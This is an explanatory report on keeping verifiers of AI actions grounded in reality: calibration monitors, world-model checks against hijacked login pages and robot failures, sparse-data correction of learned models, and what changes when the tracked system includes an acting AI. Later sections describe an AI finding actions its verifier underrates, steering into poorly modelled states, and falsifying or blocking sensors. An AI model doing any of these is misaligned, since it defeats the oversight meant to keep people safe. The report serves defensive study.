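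In one example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model gives each move a 65 to 85 per cent chance of success, but a wind from the left raises the real chance for moves to the right to 95 per cent. A bet that returns 1.1 coins on success and 0.4 on failure is fair, because 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the agent always moves right, the logarithm of the fortune grows on average by

0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 = 0.045

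per step, so the alarm comes after about ln 20/0.045 = 67 steps.

A real monitor has to learn which bets win, and this can take much longer. When the agent tried to move left 90 per cent of the time, a monitor with advance knowledge of the wind raised the alarm after about 130 steps. One that learned the probabilities separately for every cell took about 2,100 steps, because it had to relearn the same wind in each one. One that used only prediction scores took about 1,200. A monitor that also used the agent's position took about 350, because it could combine the evidence from all the cells.

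Prediction scores can also miss a large fault completely. The wind raises the agent's success rate to 95 per cent in one direction and lowers it to 55 per cent in the other. If the agent moves left and right equally often, its average success rate is 75 per cent, the middle of the model's range. Outcomes that the model gives a 75 per cent chance then happen 75 per cent of the time, so the scores look right. Only a monitor that takes direction into account can find the fault.

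Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that runs 300 gamblers with different betting rules and averages their fortunes, so the most successful rules soon dominate the average. They tested it in 23 simulated environments with runs of 10,000 steps. In all 148 cases where the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. They measured missed faults on the runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0 per cent of these, compared with 15.8 per cent for a score-based monitor and 21.5 per cent for one that learned each transition separately.

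The theory also covers systems whose state is only partly visible, provided that the model predicts the observations and the number of possible observations is finite. It therefore applies more widely than a monitor that needs the full state.

### Checking what followed an AI's action

Two systems from 2026 compare a learned world model's prediction with what happens after an AI acts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, built one for agents that operate apps and websites. A login page is normal after the agent taps "Sign in", but after "View order" it may be an attempt to steal a password. If the two pages are identical, a detector that looks only at the page gives both the same score, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

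The world model predicts a numerical description of the next screen from the current screen and the action. The software encodes the actual screen in the same form and measures how far the two descriptions differ, which takes 17 milliseconds in total. In a test, the difference was larger for the hijacked page in 219 of 222 pairs of identical login pages. The method's AUC was 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked case scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one 98.7 per cent of the time. World models that generate the next screen as an image or code and leave the comparison to another AI had an AUC of at most 0.885, and the best of them took almost two minutes per decision.

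An AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, and Zhang and colleagues don't report that rate. If the scores for attacks and legitimate pages followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that produced one false alarm per 1,000 legitimate pages would catch only about half of the attacks. An agent that views thousands of pages a day would need a threshold at least that strict.

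The size of the difference also couldn't separate attacks from harmless surprises, such as an unexpected page that doesn't ask for a password (AUC 0.513, close to chance). Using the direction of the difference, meaning which features of the screen had changed unexpectedly, raised the AUC to 0.953 after some training on labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to design a page that matches the prediction.

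*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to simulated household robots. The AI controlling the robot issues 50 actions at a time, enough for five seconds, without using new images in between. If an object slips from the gripper, the robot carries on as if it were still holding the object. A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show over the next few steps given those actions, and a small network turns persistent differences between the prediction and what the cameras do show into a risk score.

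Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using successful episodes, aiming for needless alarms in at most 5 per cent of them. They then disturbed the robot, for example by pushing an object. The monitor caught 77.9 per cent of the subsequent failures in time for a repair, and raised needless alarms in 4.8 per cent of successful episodes. An average episode lasts 39 seconds, so that is roughly one needless alarm per 14 minutes of successful work.

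The detection rate fell to 48.6 per cent without information about the robot's actions, and to 62.8 per cent when the world model kept predicting from an old image instead of restarting from the latest one. Restarting from the latest image therefore improves fault detection as well as the forecasts, since an outdated prediction differs from new images even when nothing has gone wrong.

The check was needed even when the controlling AI was confident. In natural runs, without added disturbances, almost half of all failures came from the quarter of episodes in which that AI was confident but the world model's risk score was high. The monitor caught 70.4 per cent of natural failures in time. Harmless changes, such as a shaking camera, raised the rate of needless alarms to 6.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues stress that the statistical guarantee covers only needless first alarms in conditions like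 those used to set the threshold, and doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any given failure.

### How many actions pass before an alarm?

A verifier keeps approving actions while evidence against its model builds up. The number of steps before a betting monitor raises an alarm is about ln(1/α)/g, where g is the growth rate of the fortune's logarithm. If the model gives an event the probability p and its real probability is q, the best possible bets have

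g = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The table applies this to a valve that, according to the model, sticks 10 per cent of the time, with α = 0.05.

| Real rate of sticking | Operations before the alarm | Failures beyond those the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 67 | 7 |
| 15% | 245 | 12 |
| 11% | 5,500 | 55 |

Smaller faults do less harm per operation but more in total before the alarm, because halving the gap between the real and predicted rates roughly quadruples the delay. These figures are also the best case, in which the gambler knows the real rate from the start. The score-based interval took about 200 operations to detect the 30 per cent fault, ten times as many as in the best case.

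If one approved action in 1,000 causes an accident while the model is wrong, a delay of 67 actions before the alarm gives a 6 per cent chance of at least one accident. The chance rises to 30 per cent for a delay of 350 actions and 88 per cent for 2,100. These delays apply when the monitor receives an observation after every action. If it receives one for every ten actions, ten times as many actions pass before the alarm.

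Reducing false alarms is fairly cheap by comparison. Lowering α from 0.05 to one in a million makes the delay 4.6 times as long.

A fault that appears late takes longer to find because the earlier correct predictions still count in the model's favour. Suppose the valve works as predicted for 10,000 operations and then starts to stick 30 per cent of the time. It would take almost 800 more operations, instead of 200, for the interval around the average score to exclude 0.18. Similarly, if the success rate in the wind example is 75 per cent for the first 100 steps, the gambler loses so much with the same bet that winning it back takes about 350 steps after the wind starts. Better betting rules lose less while the model is right. Designers can also restart the monitor regularly, but each restart adds a chance of a false alarm.

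Monitoring cannot warn of an accident in advance if the accident itself is the only evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives an explosion a probability of one in a million per action, and the real probability is one in 1,000. Each action without an explosion is slightly more likely under the model than under the real probability, so it counts as weak evidence for the model. The first explosion is strong evidence against the model, because it is 1,000 times as likely under the real probability, but by then it is too late. To warn earlier, the monitor would have to test the model's predictions about more frequent warning signs, such as pressure and temperature. This works only if the model's errors about those signs tend to occur together with its errors about explosions.

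### What passing every test leaves open

All these tests compare observations with predictions of them. If two states of the world produce the same observations with the same probabilities, no monitor can tell them apart, just as a detector that sees only the page cannot distinguish two identical login pages.

In the earlier example of two tanks, one has a gauge and the other has no gauge and a closed drain. If the model's estimate for the tank without a gauge is 1,000 litres too high, the innovations from the gauge still average zero, have the predicted size and show no correlation over time. Even a million passed tests would be good evidence only about the tank with the gauge. Passed tests also give no evidence about a variable that the model lacks, such as the repair crew on the power line.

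Someone has to measure the second tank to test the estimate of its level, even if only occasionally and with a dipstick. Until then, a verifier has no grounds for narrowing the range of levels that its proofs must cover, however many tests its model has passed.

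## Can learned world models be corrected by sparse observations?

For most of what an AI agent can affect, nobody has equations as good as those for airflow or orbits, so a verifier's world model may have to be a neural network trained on data. Such networks usually learn to predict one step ahead, with the true state given as input at every step, a method called **teacher forcing**. In use, they have to predict many steps ahead, so each prediction becomes the next input.

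Errors then accumulate, because each step passes on the old error and adds a new one. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and the network adds 1 unit each time in the same direction, the error after ten steps is about 26 units, although a one-step test would show only 1. The predictions can also drift into states that the training data didn't cover, where the network is likely to be less accurate.

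In *Back to the Future*, Choi, Li and Lyu (2026) describe how this happens when a robot pulls an object out of a crowded cabinet. A small error in one object's predicted position shifts the predicted moment when it touches its neighbour. That changes what the neighbour hits, and soon the network is predicting a different chain of collisions.

### Why overwriting the state can backfire

The simplest remedy is to replace the prediction with each new observation, much as the CheckVLA monitor restarted its world model from the latest camera image. In the one-variable Kalman example, this would mean a gain of 1, and the estimate would never be worse than the instrument's reading, but only because that instrument measured the whole state.

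A camera in a cabinet shows where objects are and which way they face, but the model also needs their velocities, which have to be calculated from the difference between two successive observations. If something knocked an object between the observations and it came to rest again, the calculated velocity is wrong for both moments. Measurement noise adds to the error. With a typical error of 2 centimetres in each reading and one second between readings, the calculated speed is typically off by 2.8 centimetres per second. That is almost as fast as the robot in the tests by Choi and colleagues could move the object it was retrieving, which was 3 centimetres per second. A model restarted with these velocities would predict collisions between objects that are standing still.

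Their method, DARE, corrects an earlier state instead. The model first predicts five steps without any observation. When an observation arrives, a small network uses the mismatch at the fifth step to estimate how the error built up and correct the first step. The model then reruns the other four steps, and the robot's next plan starts from the resulting state. The observation influences this state without replacing it, so velocities and contacts stay consistent with the model's rules. 4D-Var also uses later observations to correct an earlier state, but it has to search for the correction, which DARE computes in one pass through a trained network. In training, DARE is scored on the five steps after the observation, so a correction that merely copies the noise scores badly.

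The tests took place in simulated kitchen cabinets. Every fifth step, the robot received the position and orientation of every object. In the noisy runs, these readings had typical errors of 2 centimetres and 13 degrees. A run succeeded if the robot got the target out and nothing else toppled or fell. The table gives the number of successes in 20 scenes.

| Objects in the cabinet | Exact observations, no corrector | Noisy observations, overwriting | Noisy observations, DARE's corrector |
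|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| 10 | 19 | 0 | 18 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 6 |

Overwriting therefore works when the observations are exact. In the failed runs with ten objects, the neighbours moved less than in DARE's runs, which suggests the robot often stood still. The planner stops the robot when it finds no plan it predicts to be safe, and a noisy starting state can make every plan look unsafe.

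With 20 objects, even DARE usually failed. A version that kept the safety limits but didn't minimise disturbance succeeded in 14 of the 20 scenes, so the state estimate wasn't the only difficulty.

### Steering a frozen forecaster

DARE's observations are sparse in time but cover every object. *Learning to Assimilate* (Srivastava, Marouf Sofian and colleagues, 2025) addresses observations that are sparse in both time and space. Its method, CADA (Control-Augmented Data Assimilation), works on a pretrained diffusion model, which generates each new state by starting from random noise and removing it in several rounds, guided by the previous state.

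CADA leaves that model unchanged and trains a second, smaller network, the controller, to shift the input to each round. The controller learns to minimise

(expected mismatch with the observations) + β D(P‖Q)

Here Q is the original model's distribution over possible futures, P is the steered one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from Q. The constant β sets how strongly the method penalises that departure. With no restriction on P, the minimum is reached at the distribution Bayes' rule would give with the original model as the prior. The controller learns this trade-off in advance, so it can steer a new forecast without a search.

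One test used Kolmogorov flow, a standard model of two-dimensional turbulence, with readings at every fourth step. The table compares CADA's average error over 60 and 180 steps with that of the one of 16 unsteered runs that best matched the readings.

| Share of grid points read | CADA, 60 steps | CADA, 180 steps | Best unsteered run, 60 steps | Best unsteered run, 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
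| 1 in 4 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.265 | 0.447 |
| 1 in 16 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.454 |
| 1 in 64 | 0.060 | 0.286 | 0.306 | 0.488 |
| 1 in 256 | 0.424 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 2.089 |

The error is small and doesn't grow with the length of the run when at least one point in 16 is observed. At one point in 64, the results still look good over 60 steps, but the error over 180 steps is almost five times as large, so a short trial could fail to show that coverage is too thin. At one point in 256, several rival methods were more accurate than CADA over the longer run.

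These figures overstate how accurate the method would be for a verifier. The controller could look up to 16 steps ahead for the next reading, so its estimate of the present used future measurements. That is acceptable for reconstructing the past, but a verifier deciding on an action does not have future measurements. When the researchers limited the controller to looking one step ahead, the 60-step error rose from 0.024 to 0.041 with one point in 16 observed, and from 0.060 to 0.095 with one in 64. On a small weather model, the error rose by at most 7 per cent.

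Srivastava and colleagues also steered GenCast, a diffusion weather model from Google, using temperature readings every 12 hours. The temperature error, averaged over forecasts 12 to 48 hours ahead, fell from 0.77 to 0.65 degrees with a reading every 4 degrees of latitude and longitude, from 0.77 to 0.71 with one every 8 degrees, and from 0.78 to 0.74 with one every 16 degrees. The controller needed no look-ahead here because a reading arrived at every step.

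A trained controller can also fail to use information in the observations. In a test on a one-dimensional chaotic equation, the observations gave only the square of each value, which hides its sign. With one grid point in eight observed, CADA's error was 0.847, while the best rival method's was 0.154 with the same kind of observations. The researchers trained a separate controller for each type and density of observation, so a verifier that lost some of its sensors might need a different controller. They also note that steering the frozen model cannot add dynamics it lacks.

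### The floor set by wrong dynamics

How much error that leaves is the subject of a theorem by Li and Sanz-Alonso (2026), in *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics*. They studied nudging, which continuously pulls the model towards the readings, but replaced the true rules F with a learned **surrogate** F_M:

dv/dt = F_M(v) + μ[I(u) − I(v)]

As before, u is the true state and v the model's, μ is the strength of the pull and h is the spacing of the readings. Two numbers describe the surrogate's faults. δ is the largest difference between F_M and F anywhere in the region that both trajectories eventually stay in, and ℓ limits how quickly that difference changes from one state to another. If the pull is strong enough and the readings are dense enough, the initial error dies away exponentially, and in the long run

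‖v − u‖² ≤ δ²/(λ₁ν′γ)

where γ = μ − 2(C + ℓ) and ν′ = ν − μc²h²/2

C bounds how fast errors grow under the true rules, ν and λ₁ measure the system's damping, and c is a constant of the observation map. The conditions are γ > 0 and μc²h² < ν, plus some technical conditions that keep the model's state bounded.

The model's state converges to within a fixed distance of the truth, proportional to the surrogate's worst error. With a perfect surrogate, δ is zero and the remaining error vanishes. Otherwise, waiting longer doesn't remove it. For a given pull, closer spacing also stops helping beyond a certain point, since even h = 0 leaves δ²/(λ₁νγ).

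Denser readings permit a stronger pull, which lowers the floor. If the readings were exact and covered everything, the floor could be brought as close to zero as desired, because the model would simply copy the instruments. Noise prevents this because a stronger pull also draws the model towards the measurement errors, which adds a term to the bound that eventually grows with μ. For example, with complete coverage, δ = λ₁ν′ = C + ℓ = 1 and a noise term of 0.01μ²/γ, the bound on the typical error is 0.65 for a pull of 5, 0.49 for a pull of 12 and 0.74 for a pull of 50. With a perfect surrogate, the best pull would lower the bound to 0.28.

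The bound concerns a model that receives readings all the time, which is the easiest case. A verifier has to predict what happens after its last reading, and wrong rules then act without any correction. If errors grow at the rate a, a surrogate that is wrong by δ adds up to

(δ/a)(eᵃᵗ − 1)

in a time t. With errors that double every minute and a δ of 0.1 per minute, the addition after three minutes is up to 1.0, even if the starting state was exact. More observation before the action cannot reduce it. Only better rules or a shorter horizon will help.

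Designers also can't easily find out what δ is, because it is the surrogate's maximum error over a whole region of states, and a test measures the error only at the states tried. Learning can reduce δ, but it requires much more data. Based on the sufficient sample sizes that Li and Sanz-Alonso derive, halving the error takes about four times as much data if the designers already know what kinds of terms the equations contain, and at least 16 times as much for a general neural network.

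They tested the theory on the Lorenz-96 system, a standard chaotic model of weather-like behaviour, with 40 variables. One surrogate was a formula fitted from suitable terms and the other was a neural network. Without nudging, both lost track of the true state. With nudging, both followed it with a small remaining error, which was more visible for the neural network and shrank with more training data. The best nudging strength for the network was 80 with exact readings and 40 with noisy ones, as the theory would suggest. However, coverage in the main comparisons was generous, with readings supplying 30 of the system's 40 wave components to the fitted formula and 36 to the neural network almost continuously.

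### Adapting the rules while the model runs

If wrong rules limit the model's accuracy, the model could use its prediction errors to adjust the rules as well as the state, but it is hard to decide how fast the rules should change. A heavy load changes how a robot arm responds until the arm puts it down, while a knock affects the arm only for a moment. A model that adapts quickly will change its rules after a knock, and one that adapts slowly will keep predicting the motion of an unloaded arm after the arm has picked up a load.

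Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, let the model do both. It consists of three networks with fixed weights, each of which predicts the next state. Two sets of numbers modify each network's predictions:

- A fast memory reacts at once to prediction errors but shrinks by a fifth at every step, so half of it is gone after about three.
- A slow memory accumulates errors over many steps, with a gain like that of a Kalman filter, and doesn't fade.

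A further memory shifts weight towards whichever network has recently predicted best. All of this happens without retraining.

In the tests, the model observed the complete state of a robot for 64 steps, then predicted the next 40 steps (two seconds) without further observations. During the runs, the researchers changed the load, the friction or the strength of the motors, or disabled a joint. On five simulated data sets, the model's average error was 16 to 34 per cent lower than that of the best of ten other methods. On recordings of real flights in which a small aircraft's engine or control surfaces failed, its error was at least 13 per cent lower than the others'.

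The researchers also tested what the memories contributed by switching them off. For changes that happened 20 to 30 steps before the prediction began, the updates removed 33 per cent of the error at the 40th step, while the best rivals' updates removed 14 per cent. When the researchers made all the memories fade like the fast one, the updates removed only 4 per cent. As intended, the slow memory moved no further after a passing disturbance than before it. Even after at least 20 complete observations of the changed robot, two thirds of the error two seconds ahead remained.

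The equations keep every number in the fast and slow memories between −1 and 1, and the weights on the three networks add up to one. All the rules the model could ever adopt therefore belong to a family that is fixed when training ends. This helps verification because a verifier could in principle require a proof that covers the whole family, as it would for a range of starting states. That requirement might block many actions, because the family includes rules for every load and fault the memories can represent. If the verifier instead used only the rules that the memories currently select, it would have to rely on a neural network to identify correctly what had changed.

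### When the model relearns itself

A more thorough approach retrains the model on the observations themselves. The method by Adrian and colleagues that tunes a filter's inflation can learn the dynamics at the same time. It runs the filter over past observations and computes, for each time,

½ ln det S + ½ dᵀS⁻¹d

where d and S are again the innovations and their predicted covariance. The second term is half the normalized innovation squared, so it penalises predictions that miss by more than the filter expects. The first penalises a filter that avoids this by claiming to be very uncertain. The software then adjusts every parameter of the model and the filter slightly to lower the total, and starts again.

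Sparse observations can correct a learned world model only if they cover a reasonable share of the state. If they cover too little, learning from them can make the model worse. On a Lorenz-96 system with 200 variables, the best versions tested improved a faulty starting model when they observed at least 30 per cent of the variables. With only 10 or 20 per cent observed, every version made the forecasts worse than they were before learning.

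Adrian and colleagues warn that good filtering doesn't prove that the method has found the right parameters. Settings in the filter can compensate for errors in the dynamics. Suppose a variable grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, but the model has learned 1.1 along with an inflation so high that the gain is 0.9. When the true value is 50, the analysis is on average only about 0.5 too low, which is smaller than the instrument's noise if the noise variance is 1. But the forecast for ten steps later is 128, while the true value will be about 310. A verifier relies on that forecast, so it has to test the analyses and also the predictions over the full horizon of its proofs.

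Retraining also leaves the verifier with proofs about a model that is no longer in use. A proof that an action is safe under the old rules does not directly show that it is safe under the new ones, and the tests that the old model passed are not evidence for the new model.

Some old proofs may still hold after a small update. If the new rules differ from the old by at most Δ in every state, predictions from the same starting state differ by at most (Δ/a)(eᵃᵗ − 1), by the same argument as for δ. If errors double every minute, this is about 10Δ after three minutes. A proof that the system stays at least 1 unit from harm would then still rule out harm after any update with Δ below 0.1. For a retrained neural network, however, proving that the rules changed by at most Δ in every state may be as hard as repeating the original proof.

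Adrian and colleagues learn from a batch of past data, then hold the parameters fixed and test them on observations that weren't used for learning. A verifier's designers could do the same, and put a new model into service only after repeating the proofs for it. The test needs fresh data because training has already made the innovations on the old data look as good as possible. Until the new model is ready, the verifier would have to widen its allowance for model error or block more actions, because its current rules are known to be out of date. Adrian and colleagues suggest continuous learning as a future extension, but that would leave no pause to check each version.

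### How far the tests are from open-ended settings

All these tests gave the model a fixed list of variables. In the fluid and Lorenz-96 experiments, the true system followed known equations, and a simulation provided its exact state. The GenCast test used real weather, but its readings were points sampled from gridded fields, and it covered only temperature and forecasts up to two days ahead.

The robot experiments are also limited in scope. DARE handled objects it had never seen in training, but the researchers gave it each object's exact shape, mass and mass distribution. ε-WM works with quantities such as joint angles and speeds, and leaves camera images and the control of real robots to future work. Its real flight data come from recordings, so its predictions did not affect what the aircraft did.

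When an agent manages a company's computers or buys supplies, new programs, accounts and people appear while it works, and the world model may have no variable for them. Steering a frozen model or adjusting its memories would not add one. Designers can also cover the limited range of mass and friction in training, but it's unclear what data would prepare a model for a reorganised department or a new law. The results are most relevant to a verifier for a closed physical system, such as a warehouse robot, with known objects and sensor readings every few steps.

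## What changes when the system being tracked includes an AI that acts?

A storm follows the same path whether or not ECMWF's model predicts it well. An AI that needs a verifier's approval to act may behave differently where the verifier's world model is wrong, because it searches for actions the verifier will approve, and some of these will be riskier than the model predicts. The comparison with weather and orbits also weakens where people react to forecasts, where nobody knows the system's rules, and where an actor can affect the sensors.

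### Searching for approval

Suppose an AI considers 100 actions, each with a 5 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. The model's risk predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 in 1,000. The AI proposes the action with the lowest predicted risk. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the predicted risk of this action is about 2.5 in 1,000, half the real figure.

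This happens without any intent to deceive. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing it also selects for favourable errors. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.85 standard deviations with three to about 3.2 with 1,000 and about 4.9 with a million. With a million candidates, the action in the example seems almost free of risk.

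If the actions' true risks differ, part of the apparent safety is real. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more. Suppose the true risks also have a standard deviation of 1 in 1,000. The safest-looking of 100 actions then has a predicted risk of about 1.5 in 1,000 and a real risk of about 3.2 in 1,000, which is lower than the average action's risk but more than twice the prediction.

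A verifier can correct for this if it knows both spreads. Half the variation in the predictions here is error, so the verifier should move each prediction halfway back to the average of 5. The prediction of 1.5 then becomes 3.2, which is right on average. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post about the effect, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of adjustment.

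The adjustment fails if the model has blind spots. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, but the model predicts no risk from it because it lacks a variable. An action picked at random would be one of these 0.1 per cent of the time. If the AI instead picks the safest-looking of 100 actions, it will pick a dangerous one whenever the 100 include one, which is 9.5 per cent of the time. Over ten such choices, the chance of picking at least one dangerous action is 63 per cent.

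Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured the effect with small computer programs, where running a program shows exactly how good it is. Their learned verifier never ran the programs and scored them only by their length and the instructions they contained. When the best of 2,048 candidates was chosen by running them all, it gave the right output in 83 per cent of test cases. When the learned verifier chose instead, results improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell to 10 per cent at 2,048, while the scores it gave its choices kept rising. In a larger set of programs, the results levelled off instead of falling.

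They also tested language models as judges of code. Another AI prompted to inflate the judge's scores failed, but choosing the highest-scored answers from a batch of honest ones produced a gap of 0.53 between the score and the result of running the code. A verifier's designers therefore can't rule out such a gap by showing that the AI isn't trying to mislead.

Some verifier errors do little harm. In the training experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier that lacked one rule produced AI systems about as good as those trained with a correct verifier. It misjudged how good actions were but still ranked them almost correctly. Random errors at a rate of 5 per cent also did little damage, though higher rates did more. These results are only partly reassuring for a gatekeeper, which compares each action's risk with a fixed limit. A gatekeeper that underestimates every risk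 by half ranks actions perfectly but still approves some that it should block.

Re-grounding can help if the observations cover the actions the AI chooses. Reddy M and Karmakar repeatedly ran the programs that their verifier rated highest and retrained it on the results. This nearly closed the gap between the verifier's scores and the programs' true quality, using about a tenth of the test results needed when running random programs. Running a bad program in their experiment hurt nobody, but when an action could do irreversible harm, a verifier has to learn from simulations or from smaller actions that share the same weakness.

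An AI also influences which states the system visits. It could steer the system into one of the rare states where errors grow fastest and keep it there. An observation interval based on the system's usual behaviour would then be too long.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A verifier can include the direct effect of the AI's next action in its forecast because that action is known in advance, whereas satellite trackers often learn of a manoeuvre only afterwards. The reactions of people and other automated systems are harder to include. After the geomagnetic storm of May 2024, thousands of satellites corrected their orbits and made existing predictions useless, although none of them was reacting to the predictions.

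Forecasts of human behaviour can provoke such reactions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence their own outcomes, such as traffic forecasts that send drivers to another road. Suppose a main road would have a 30-minute delay if the forecast were zero, and each minute of predicted delay keeps away enough drivers to shorten the real delay by s minutes:

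real delay = 30 − s × predicted delay

Each day, the service uses yesterday's real delay as its new forecast. If s is 0.5 and the first forecast is 30 minutes, the next are 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and they eventually settle at 20, where the forecast matches the real delay. If s is 1, the forecasts keep alternating between 30 and 0. Every measurement is exact, but each reflects how drivers reacted to the previous forecast. Updating more often would only speed up the swings.

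Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for such retraining to settle. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give it as

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the model's error score, which measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters, and β is an upper limit on how fast the score's slope changes as the data or parameters change. If the condition holds, the distance from the stable model is multiplied by at most εβ/γ in each round. In the traffic example with a squared-error score, γ and β are equal and ε is s, so s must be below 1.

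Forecasts can sometimes settle even when reactions are stronger. If the traffic service forecast the average of all real delays since it started, its forecasts with s = 1 would be 30, 0 and then 15, where they would stay. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes Farina and Perdomo's general result that a learning method whose total error stays close to that of the best fixed model produces a stable mixture of models, however strongly the world reacts. This guarantee covers the average over many rounds, but a verifier needs one that covers the next action.

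A stable forecast can also be harmful. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. A verifier could do the same if it wrongly expected a supplier to go bankrupt and blocked all orders to it. The supplier then fails as forecast, so the innovation is zero and triggers no alarm.

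To avoid this, the model has to represent how the world would react to a different forecast or action. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that data collected under a single model usually isn't enough to learn this, so someone has to vary the forecasts and watch what happens. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Real-world evidence is also scarce. Most experiments add an invented reaction to an existing data set, partly because real reactions can take years.

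Robotics researchers have made more progress with a smaller version of the problem. **Conformal prediction** sets a safety margin from past errors. If a vehicle's predictions of where pedestrians would walk were within 1 metre in 95 per cent of trials, the vehicle stays at least 1 metre away from the predicted path. But pedestrians react to how the vehicle drives, so changing the margin also changes the errors it was based on. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

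One remedy is to limit how much a change in driving can increase the errors. If it can add at most 0.2 metres, a margin of 1.2 metres preserves the 95 per cent guarantee after the change. Another is to recalibrate repeatedly. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which this converges and reports success rates up to 9.6 per cent better than similar methods in simulations with two or three agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some existing methods guarantee only eventual convergence or a correct average over the long run. Such a method could allow collisions while still adjusting.

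### Physical, digital and social systems

The comparison with weather and orbits holds to different degrees in different domains.

| | Air and orbits | Software | Markets and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Well-tested equations | Written in the code | No tested equations |
| State | Estimated from instruments | Much of it can be read exactly | Partly hidden in people's plans and private records |
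| Reaction to forecasts | None from the air, some from satellite operators | From users and other programs | Common and often strong |
| Pausing or copying the system | Impossible | Often possible | Impossible |

Weather forecasters use the equations of physics both to predict the weather and to infer quantities their instruments don't measure from ones they do. This is how 4D-Var can infer winds from moving moisture. A company's bank balance doesn't determine its managers' intentions in the same way, so observing a small share of an institution reveals much less about the rest. Statistical patterns may help infer some of what isn't observed, but they can change once people act on them.

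Software is the easiest case. A verifier can read a file's contents without measurement error, and that reading stays accurate until something changes the file. If other programs might change it, the verifier can often lock the file until the action is complete, which removes the latency problem. It can also run the action in a copy of the system first, whereas weather forecasters can neither pause the atmosphere nor test actions on a copy of it.

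These advantages apply only to what the verifier can read. A program may also depend on things it can't, such as a remote server, a faulty chip or a person who is about to click a link. The verifier may be able to predict exactly how deleting an account will change a database, but not how it will affect the business that relied on the account.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will vary in quality and suggest combining stronger models of engineered systems with weaker ones of people. The guarantee for an action then depends on the weakest model needed to prove it. For example, the code may be enough to prove that a payment program never sends the same payment twice, but proving that a payment won't bankrupt the recipient's competitor requires a model of the market.

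### When some sensors are false

An AI's actions can affect what a verifier measures, either deliberately or by accident, as when a warehouse robot stacks boxes in front of a camera. Weather forecasters also have to deal with faulty instruments, but nobody is choosing which ones fail. A verifier tracking an AI therefore has to check whether it could still work out the state if some readings were false and it didn't know which.

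If every sensor measures the same quantity, the verifier needs a majority of them to be true. When two thermometers disagree, it can't tell which is wrong, but if only one of three is wrong, it is the one that disagrees with the other two. For systems with many variables, Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) give the exact condition in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*. If up to s sensors may be false, the readings determine the state if and only if the system remains observable after removing any 2s sensors.

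The number is 2s because two rival explanations are possible. If two different states would produce the same readings on every sensor outside some group of 2s, then half of the group's readings could match one state while the rest match the other. Either half could be false, and the readings from the remaining sensors wouldn't show which.

The total number of sensors can be misleading. A factory may have 100 sensors, but if only two provide information about the level in one tank, one false gauge makes that level unknowable. According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), the system's state cannot be recovered once more than half the sensors are false. If one software fault could affect 25 cameras, then s, the number of sensors that could be false, is at least 25.

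Checking the condition can take a lot of computation. With 50 sensors, five of which may be false, there are about 10 billion groups of ten to remove and test. Mao and colleagues prove that both this check and recovering the state are computationally hard in general. An efficient method exists if at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each of the system's modes (the patterns that grow or shrink at their own rates). Designers could aim to meet this requirement from the start.

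The theorem assumes linear rules, a perfect model and true sensors without noise. Real instruments have errors, so even with enough sensors a verifier would recover a range of possible states.

Sensors that reveal tampering make the task easier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proposed devices that erase their secret keys when someone interferes with them, so they can no longer sign their readings. The verifier then knows which sensors to ignore, and the system only has to remain observable after any s sensors are removed, rather than any 2s. Such a device protects the sensor's readings but not the scene in front of the sensor, so it wouldn't help with the boxes.

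### Two objections to the framework

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about the physical world need measurements that nobody can make. Even a verifier with a perfect model would need detailed data on the initial conditions, and collecting that data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. In Dickson's example, the human body, a verifier could not expect to start from a complete description of a person, because Google researchers spent years mapping only about a millionth of a brain.

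ECMWF produces useful weather forecasts with far fewer observations than variables, so complete data aren't always necessary. But those forecasts aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and they depend on physical links that are missing in many other domains. Dickson's objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it applies to most cases that involve people's bodies or intentions.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, made a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a proof relative to a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit" because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

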